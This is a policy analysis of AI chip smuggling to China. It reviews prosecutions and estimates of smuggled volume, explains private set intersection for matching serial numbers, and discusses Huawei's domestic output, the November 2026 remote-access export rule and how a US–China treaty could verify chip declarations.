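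One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Sun's plea makes the general account more credible but does not establish what the other defendants did. Super Micro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw's trial has reportedly moved to March 2027. The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant.

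### Payments, seizures and Chinese documents

Payment records are central to a smaller American case too. ALX Solutions exported goods to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but the Department of Justice alleges that it received no money from the companies it named as recipients. Companies in Hong Kong and China paid it instead, including one Chinese company that paid $1 million in January 2024. A customs service that could match each export with its payment would have an unusually good test for diversion, but customs declarations rarely include the payer's name, and banks don't normally know which shipment a payment is for.

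Labels are easier for customs to check, as Malaysian officers showed when they seized the 30 servers declared as electric components at Kuala Lumpur's airport. Other sellers have described their chips as tea or toys, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. If the seller declares the true value, tea at $3,000 per kilogram will stand out. If the seller also understates the value, officers have to X-ray the cargo or compare the declared cargo with what arrived.

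In an August 2026 indictment, prosecutors in Taiwan allege that 74 servers from an order of 130 reached China, while the other 56 were stopped. Counting the servers after the first deliveries might have revealed the shortage before all 74 had gone.

Some documents that can identify the seller appear only after the servers arrive, too late to stop the shipment. Tax invoices, which Chinese buyers need to reclaim value-added tax, revealed servers at Sharetronic, a Chinese company. Serial numbers in Chinese documents also connected servers to Aperia, a Singapore cloud company.

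| Case | False record | What exposed it | Comparison that could have flagged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | Statements to Lenovo about the user; export filings for "adapters" | A detained shipment in Atlanta, then a tip about a warehouse | Named user against source of payment; exporter against its address |
| Super Micro | Allegedly, end-user documents, leases and stickers on replicas | Compliance holds and audits; security cameras recorded the staging | Servers bought against electricity used |
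| ALX Solutions | Allegedly, product labels and recipients | Export and payment records | Named recipient against payer |
| Kuala Lumpur airport | Description as electric components | Customs seizure | Cargo arriving against cargo leaving, by weight and number of pieces |

In three of the four cases, the useful comparison needs a record that customs services don't normally hold, such as a bank transfer or an electricity bill. Better software for customs data alone would probably have helped most in the Malaysian case and with the later Gatekeeper shipments.

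### From known cases to a total

These cases cover only the smuggling that someone noticed. To estimate the rest, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) starts with a list of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025, and then adjusts for allegations that may be false and for smuggling that nobody detected. In simplified form:

total smuggled = alleged amount × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

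The two shares resemble precision and recall.

The alleged total is about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000, together almost nine-tenths of the total. Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Super Micro servers reached China, along with between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 unaccounted-for chips. It then reduces the whole estimate by about 20 percent to allow for inaccurate reports.

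A rough calculation with middle values starts with three-quarters of the Super Micro amount (106,000 H100-equivalents), half of Megaspeed's (55,500) and about 30,000 from the other cases. The sum is about 191,000, and 80 percent of that is 153,000. If journalists and investigators detected a quarter of all smuggling, the total would be 153,000 ÷ 0.25, or about 612,000.

Epoch AI instead runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from a plausible range for each input. The median result for this method is 530,000, with a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

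Most of that range comes from the detection rate. The table repeats the simplified calculation and changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Low value | Total | High value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of smuggling detected | 10% | 1.53 million | 80% | 191,000 |
| General accuracy of reports | 61% | 467,000 | 94% | 719,000 |

Changing only the detection rate produces nearly the whole of Epoch AI's interval. Changing the accuracy of the reports moves the total much less.

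Yet the detection rate is a guess. Epoch AI's median of 25 percent draws on studies of other offenses, which estimate that about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud is detected. Epoch AI's main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, while a note gives 10 to 60 percent. Epoch AI argues that the rate should be higher than for drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender often reveals earlier shipments. That argument is sensible, but it doesn't establish whether the rate is 15 percent or 50 percent.

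The guess is especially uncertain because the list contains few large cases. A detection rate of 25 percent implies that smugglers moved three undetected chips for every detected one. Two schemes account for most of the detected chips, so the undetected ones would have to come from several more schemes of that size or from many small ones. Large schemes may also be easier to detect because they attract auditors, in which case the true total could be well below the median.

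The result also depends on how much of the Super Micro allegation is true. The indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China, though it alleges that most of the customer's purchases went there. If $510 million were the full amount, the simplified calculation would give about 370,000 instead of 612,000. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000, which seems slightly too confident for a list of mostly unproved allegations.

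### Counting sellers inside China

Epoch AI also gauges the total by estimating how many smuggled chips dealers sell in China. Selling them is not illegal there, so dealers advertise fairly openly. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, and The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell restricted chips.

Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the chips each sells in a year, then adds chips smuggled by buyers who make their own arrangements. For 2024, it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers and between 204 and 12,000 chips per seller. It also assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through these sellers. If 75 sellers each sold 1,600 chips, they would sell 120,000 in all, and the total number smuggled would be about 146,000.

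Sales per dealer are the weakest input, because the high value is almost 60 times the low one. Some sellers told reporters they handled dozens of chips a month, while one described a single order for 2,000. Epoch AI allows for even larger dealers during the months in 2025 when the United States banned Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. The Financial Times had reported that one dealer sold almost $400 million of chips in that period.

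This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI then averages random samples from the two methods' estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because it is based on specific cases. The combined median is 660,000, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The combined median is closer to 700,000 than to 530,000, even though the lower estimate has more weight. Both methods sometimes produce very high totals, and these pull an average up more than low totals pull it down. For example, if one method gives 300,000 and the other 1.5 million, their plain average is 900,000, which is three times the lower figure but 60% of the higher one.

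Averaging also narrows the range, so that the top is about 5.5 times the bottom, compared with around 9 times for the diversion method and 10 times for the resale method. This extra precision is real only if the two methods' errors are independent, but the methods share some evidence. Five dealers appear in both lists, although they account for only about 9,000 chips. The overlap may be larger between the Super Micro servers and the $1 billion of chips that the Financial Times reported were on the Chinese market from April to July 2025. Epoch AI says it can't tell how many of these were the same machines.

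### Why three estimates look alike

CNAS had made a similar estimate in June 2025, for 2024 alone. Its median was about 140,000 chips, but it thought the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its model has two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, buy large quantities from server makers and send some of them to China. The alleged Super Micro scheme, which became public nine months after the estimate, looks a lot like the second route.

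CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS considers these figures unreliable because dealers can advertise chips they haven't bought yet, and two dealers can advertise the same chips.

ChinaTalk used CNAS's figure for 2024 and added its own simulation for 2025. The table compares the results in H100-equivalents, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. Epoch AI converted CNAS's figure to H100-equivalents.

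| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | about 140,000, from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

ChinaTalk treated CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100-equivalents. But CNAS assumed that about a third were A100s, which are much slower, so Epoch AI's conversion gives only 103,000. The low end of ChinaTalk's interval for both years combined also equals the sum of the two years' low ends, and the high end equals the sum of their high ends. That makes the interval too wide, unless an error in one year's estimate always came with a similar error in the other.

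Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is about 30 percent higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips and 54 percent higher in computing power. The gap is larger in computing power because Epoch AI assumes that roughly half of the smuggled chips were Blackwells, each of which counts as more than two H100s. Evidence from the Super Micro indictment and the Financial Times suggests that many were Blackwells, but neither source measured the share.

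The three medians are not independent, so their closeness is less reassuring than it seems. ChinaTalk's total includes CNAS's estimate, and Epoch AI's resale model uses CNAS's figures for the number of sellers and sales per seller. All three also use many of the same news reports. An order for 2,400 chips worth $120 million appears in both CNAS's evidence and Epoch AI's list, as does a deal worth $103 million. CNAS cites a Singapore fraud case involving $390 million of servers. Epoch AI lists $250 million for Aperia and $140 million for a man named Li Ming, which add up to the same amount and probably come from that case.

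New evidence can therefore change several estimates at once. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose 30 percent, from 240,000 before the Super Micro charges to 312,000 afterwards. The rise came from one indictment, which added public evidence about smuggling that had already happened.

Serial numbers could replace some of the guesswork about what share of smuggling is detected. Suppose investigators listed 1,000 chips that had gone missing outside China, and separately read the serial numbers of 500 smuggled chips inside China. If 100 of the 500 were on the missing list, the list would cover about a fifth of all smuggled chips, and the total would be around 5,000. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by tagging some animals and checking what share of a later catch is tagged. The method would fail if the chips read in China were not a representative sample. For example, if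 investigators looked mainly at data centers supplied by smugglers they already knew, too many of the chips would be on the missing list and the estimate would be too low.

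## What trade records leave out: closed data, domestic chips and rented computing

The tagging method needs two lists of serial numbers, one of chips missing outside China and one of chips found inside it. The holders of these lists rarely want to share them with each other. Even complete lists would miss chips that China makes and uses at home, because those chips never pass through customs. They would also miss rented computing, since a company in Shanghai can use chips in Malaysia without moving them.

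### Why governments keep trade records closed

US law makes export filings confidential unless the Commerce Department decides that releasing them is in the national interest. By contrast, bills of lading for sea cargo entering the United States are public, and data companies resell them, although a company can ask customs to hide its name. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that the disclosure law covers ship manifests but not aircraft manifests, so the public records leave out AI servers that arrive by air.

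Many other countries publish only totals by product and trading partner. Data companies sell individual records for some of these countries, including the Malaysian and Indonesian records that Bloomberg used to count Megaspeed's imports. Governments can close these sources. In 2022 India made it an offense to publish details of traders' customs declarations without legal authority.

An international body that checked chip declarations would need far more from each state than any state now publishes:

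- an opening list of chips by serial number, model and building;
- every later import, export and domestic sale, with the date and both parties;
- factory output and retirements;
- the customs entries, waybills and contracts behind a sample of these records.

Companies would object to such a list because it would reveal their suppliers and pace of expansion to competitors. Armed forces and intelligence agencies would object to having their buildings named. Laws can also prevent disclosure, as they do for the OPCW members that cannot share a company's trade data. China's Data Security Law bars organizations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval.

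China would also have a more practical reason to refuse, because its import records could identify the people who supply its companies with restricted chips, and American prosecutors would want those names.

### Matching serial numbers without showing the lists

Two parties can find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest, using a method called private set intersection. One common version relies on a kind of scrambling that gives the same result in either order. Each party picks a secret key and raises every number to the power of that key, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime number p:

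(xᵃ)ᵇ = (xᵇ)ᵃ (mod p)

Here x stands for a serial number, a is one party's key and b is the other's.

Suppose Taiwan recorded exports of chips A, B and C to Malaysia, and Malaysia recorded imports of B, C and D. In this toy example the prime is 23, Taiwan's key is 3 and Malaysia's is 5.

| Chip | Number | Scrambled by Taiwan only | Scrambled by Malaysia only | Scrambled by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
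| A | 4 | 18 | – | 3 |
| B | 9 | 16 | 8 | 6 |
| C | 13 | 12 | 4 | 18 |
| D | 18 | – | 3 | 4 |

Taiwan sends Malaysia 18, 16 and 12. Malaysia applies its own key and returns 3, 6 and 18 in the same order. It also sends its own scrambled list, 8, 4 and 3, which Taiwan scrambles again to get 6, 18 and 4. Taiwan now has two doubly scrambled lists with 6 and 18 in common, so it knows that Malaysia recorded B and C but not A. It also learns that Malaysia recorded one other chip, but not which one. If the two governments wanted to reveal only the number of matches, Malaysia could shuffle Taiwan's list before returning it.

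With a prime this small, anyone could try every key in a minute, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long or an equivalent method based on elliptic curves. The keys matter because serial numbers follow patterns. If each side scrambled its list with a public formula and no key, the other could run every plausible serial number through the same formula and look for matches.

A dishonest party can still try to learn what is on the other party's list by adding guessed serial numbers to its own. The manufacturer could prevent this by attaching a digital signature to each serial number, so that only numbers with a valid signature count. Clerical errors are harder to handle because the numbers must match exactly. If a clerk types the letter O for a zero, a chip will appear to be missing, and the scrambling hides the similarity between the two numbers that would have revealed the mistake.

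Private matching also can't show whether either list is true. Taiwan's export list and Malaysia's import list would still match if a server arrived in Malaysia as declared and left for Shanghai a week later. To find that server, investigators would have to match Malaysia's imports against a list of chips in China, and China would have to include smuggled chips on that list.

The closest working examples using government records come from Estonia. They use a related technique, secure multiparty computation, in which several servers hold meaningless fragments of the data and jointly calculate a result. In 2013 the Estonian parliament voted to make companies list their invoices so that the tax and customs board could compare sellers' records with buyers'. The president refused to sign the law, partly over confidentiality. The software company Cybernetica then built a prototype that made the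 comparison without exposing the invoices. The board evaluated it, but the reporting system Estonia introduced in late 2014 used ordinary databases.

Private matching worked on real tax records in 2015, when Estonian researchers linked about 10 million of them to half a million education records to study working students. In 2022 the United Nations and four national statistics offices began testing similar methods on trade figures, starting with data that was already public. No customs service seems to have used private matching on chip serial numbers. The mathematics is ready, but governments would first have to collect lists of those numbers.

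### Chips that never cross a border

Private matching helps only with chips that appear on somebody's list. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, designs Ascend AI chips. The Chinese foundry SMIC makes many of them, and Chinese data centers install them, so the finished chips don't have to appear in a customs entry.

The three inputs to domestic chipmaking listed below pass through customs, at least in part, and each sets a rough ceiling on how many chips a country can make.

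| Input | HS code | How it limits output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | 8486.20 | A lithography machine can process only so many wafers an hour | The same machines make phone processors, and they last for decades |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor | 8542.32, with all other memory | Each AI chip needs a fixed number of stacks | Stockpiles; growing Chinese production |
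| Blank silicon wafers | 3818.00 | Each wafer yields a limited number of processors | Every kind of chip uses them, and China also makes its own |

The scarcest input sets the ceiling:

maximum output = the smaller of (wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

SMIC keeps its yield secret, but an analyst wouldn't need it to estimate the most chips Huawei could make if memory were the tighter limit. Yield is the share of dies, the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer, that work. Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two dies with eight HBM stacks, and a wafer has room for roughly 80 dies of that size. Suppose Huawei had 100,000 wafers and 6 million stacks in a year. The wafers would be enough for 800,000 chips at a 20 percent yield and 2 million at 50 percent, but the memory would be enough for only 750,000.

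Memory is also a good input to watch because three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and their sales records are outside China's control. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had obtained about 13 million HBM stacks before the United States restricted exports in December 2024. That is enough for about 1.6 million 910C chips, which use eight stacks each. Foreign memory supplies will limit Chinese chip production less as Chinese memory improves. The Chinese company CXMT is developing HBM, and Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next Ascend chips would use memory of its own design.

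Some dies for Huawei's Ascend processors were also imported under another buyer's name. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, TSMC made more than 2 million of them for a customer that turned out to be supplying Huawei. An analyst who assumed that SMIC had made every Ascend processor would overestimate what Chinese factories can do and might then expect too many chips in later years.

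Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 differed by a factor of four. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. The gap may partly reflect whether an estimate includes chips assembled from the TSMC dies. For 2026, Bloomberg reported a plan to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies, enough for 800,000 chips if each contained two, though actual output could fall short.

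A 910C has roughly 0.8 times the peak speed of an H100. If all the chips were 910Cs, the two estimates for 2025 would differ by 480,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the computing power that Epoch AI's figures imply for the whole of China. Import records could probably expose a Chinese declaration that was far too low, but they could not establish whether China had made 300,000 chips or 600,000. To determine that, inspectors would have to count chips as they left the packaging plants.

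### Why the United States and China are hard to check in different ways

The United States imports most of its AI chips, mainly from Taiwan and often through server factories in Mexico. The Nvidia wafers that TSMC began making in Arizona in October 2025 at first had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Trade records therefore cover the American chip inventory fairly well, but they will cover less of it as packaging plants open in the United States.

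However, China would have to believe those records. The American customs records come from the other party to the agreement. Taiwan's come from a government that Beijing doesn't recognize, and Comtrade has no separate reports from Taiwan because it is not a UN member. Mexico's records might be the most acceptable to China, but they cover only part of the trade.

Small percentage errors also matter more in the American inventory because it is much larger. By Epoch AI's estimate, the United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022. If inspectors could not account for 5 percent of the American chips, the missing computing power would equal more than a third of China's total. A 5 percent error in China's inventory would equal less than 1 percent of the American total. In a mutual agreement, the two countries would have to decide whether to allow each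 side the same percentage of missing chips or the same number, and they would have reason to prefer different answers.

### Renting a chip that stays put

A declared chip can also be where its owner says it is and still serve a foreign customer, who sends it data and receives the results over the internet. No goods cross a border, so customs has no record of the transaction. Countries publish figures on trade in services, but these are totals from company surveys, and they would not include the rental if a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary signed the contract.

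For years US export rules mostly did not restrict renting computing power. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing cloud computing was not subject to export controls. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips could apparently rent them in nearby countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) connects this to the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers of AI chips. Renting is therefore another innocent explanation for a surge in a small country's chip imports, at least under the rules as most companies then understood them.

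### The rule of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule that restricts such rentals. The rule took effect three days later. Its text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), calls AI "Super Intelligence", as a recent executive order requires. Two parts of the rule matter for checking declarations.

The first covers data centers anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement applies above 12 million points of total processing performance, the measure of peak speed also used in the US chip tariff. An H200 scores 15,832 points, so the limit is about 758 H200s. The Vanguard USA's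 *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar estimate of 750.

In the earlier example of 100 servers, the Malaysian data center has 800 chips. If they were B200s, at about 36,000 points each, the operator could rent roughly 333 of them to Chinese companies before it needed a license.

The license requirement can also arise long after the sale. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that BIS treats a change to a prohibited use as a transfer, even if the equipment stays in the same building with the same operator. A new rental contract can therefore trigger the requirement. Data centers that already serve such customers must have a license, not just a pending application, by February 17, 2027.

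Operators can't easily tell how much they are allowed to rent out. The limit applies to one data center or to several "linked" ones that share work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that it is unclear whether an operator must add separate Chinese customers together. On its face, the rule allows a Chinese company to rent 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected operators. Splitting the work this way would make it awkward to train one large model, but much less awkward to run finished models for many users.

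The rule also covers customers' customers, so a license may be necessary if a Singaporean firm rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese company. Suppliers have to ask the data center how it screens its customers, and if it can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the prohibited use. This gives operators a strong reason to keep ownership records, but suppliers have little way to check what operators tell them about their customers. Electricity use shows that chips are running, but not who they are running for.

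The second part adds a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion likely. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports each transaction.

### A new stream of declarations

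Those reports are the closest the United States has come to collecting regular declarations of chip flows in Southeast Asia. They are due by the first business day of the following month. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each report must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product name and stock code, its processing performance, the quantity and the date.

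BIS could total these quantities by company and compare them with what Malaysia's data centers report under the law that its trade minister wants. A product code is also much better than an HS code, because it distinguishes an AI server from a gaming PC. But National Law Review's list does not include serial numbers, so BIS could not tell which chips were missing. Adding serial numbers to the form would probably be the cheapest improvement, since server makers already record them.

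The monthly reports cover only the exempt buyers, which are probably not the riskiest. Other buyers in the five countries need a license, but a license application describes planned shipments, so BIS would still have to find out what arrived. A buyer could also get into the exempt group by claiming a false parent company. An American address can be misleading, as with Airvres, the Californian company with a Chinese parent.

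A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 already requires some license applicants to list remote users that are located in China, Russia or six other places, or that have a parent company there.

A smaller set of declarations will come from an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which suggest products or videos to users. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier using the exception must tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power it receives and what checks the supplier made. Katten also points out that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exception by suggesting that data centers running these systems will need a license after 90 days anyway. The exception would be hard to police in any case, because a chip used to recommend videos can also train a language model, and an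 inspector could not detect this by counting chips.

BIS now maintains that its existing controls always covered data centers where a restricted company remotely used more than half of the computing power. Holland & Knight report that BIS wants companies that broke this requirement to disclose it voluntarily, but Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. Few operators are likely to admit breaking a rule they didn't think existed, so voluntary disclosures will be a poor source of data on past rentals.

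The rule may face a broader legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS appears to be regulating a service that foreigners provide to other foreigners, and that BIS had earlier asked Congress for that power. If a court struck down the limit on rentals, the license requirement for the five countries might survive because it concerns physical goods.

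Even if the rule stands, it could increase smuggling. A Chinese company that can no longer rent 5,000 chips in Johor has more reason to buy them on the grey market. Analysts who see more mismatches in 2027 will have to ask whether detection has improved or the rule has shifted demand from rented chips to smuggled ones.

### One enforcer or two equal parties

All of these declarations go to one government, which decides what counts as a violation and how to respond. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status under US export controls. Malaysia can face these measures even if it disputes the American finding. BIS can also restrict a company on suspicion, without proving in court that it diverted anything.

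A treaty between the United States and China could not work this way. If BIS told a treaty body that 50,000 chips had gone missing, China would ask for evidence and would be unlikely to accept American companies' secret filings to an American agency. China would also want to know how many chips the United States itself holds, which the November rule does not establish. If American officials ran a chip registry, they could leave out chips belonging to the US military.

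For both sides to accept the data, it has to come from a process that neither can secretly alter. Chipmakers could sign each chip's record at the factory and give copies to both parties at the same time. Inspectors from each side could choose which chips to check in the other's data centers. The parties would also have to agree on how the data may not be used. China is unlikely to declare smuggled chips if the United States can use the declaration to prosecute the sellers, so an honest opening inventory might require an amnesty for past purchases, which American prosecutors would dislike.

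New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, shows that rivals can agree on such a process. Each missile and bomber had a unique identifier. The two governments exchanged lists of these identifiers twice a year, and inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year to check the lists against the weapons. Neither side needed trade records, because each built its own weapons and the other's inspectors could read the identifiers directly.

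The exchanges stopped after Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Trade records have an advantage over such exchanges because a state's trading partners keep their own. China could withdraw from a chip agreement and close its data centers to inspectors, but South Korea would still know how much memory it had sold to Chinese companies, and the Netherlands would know how many lithography machines it had sold them.
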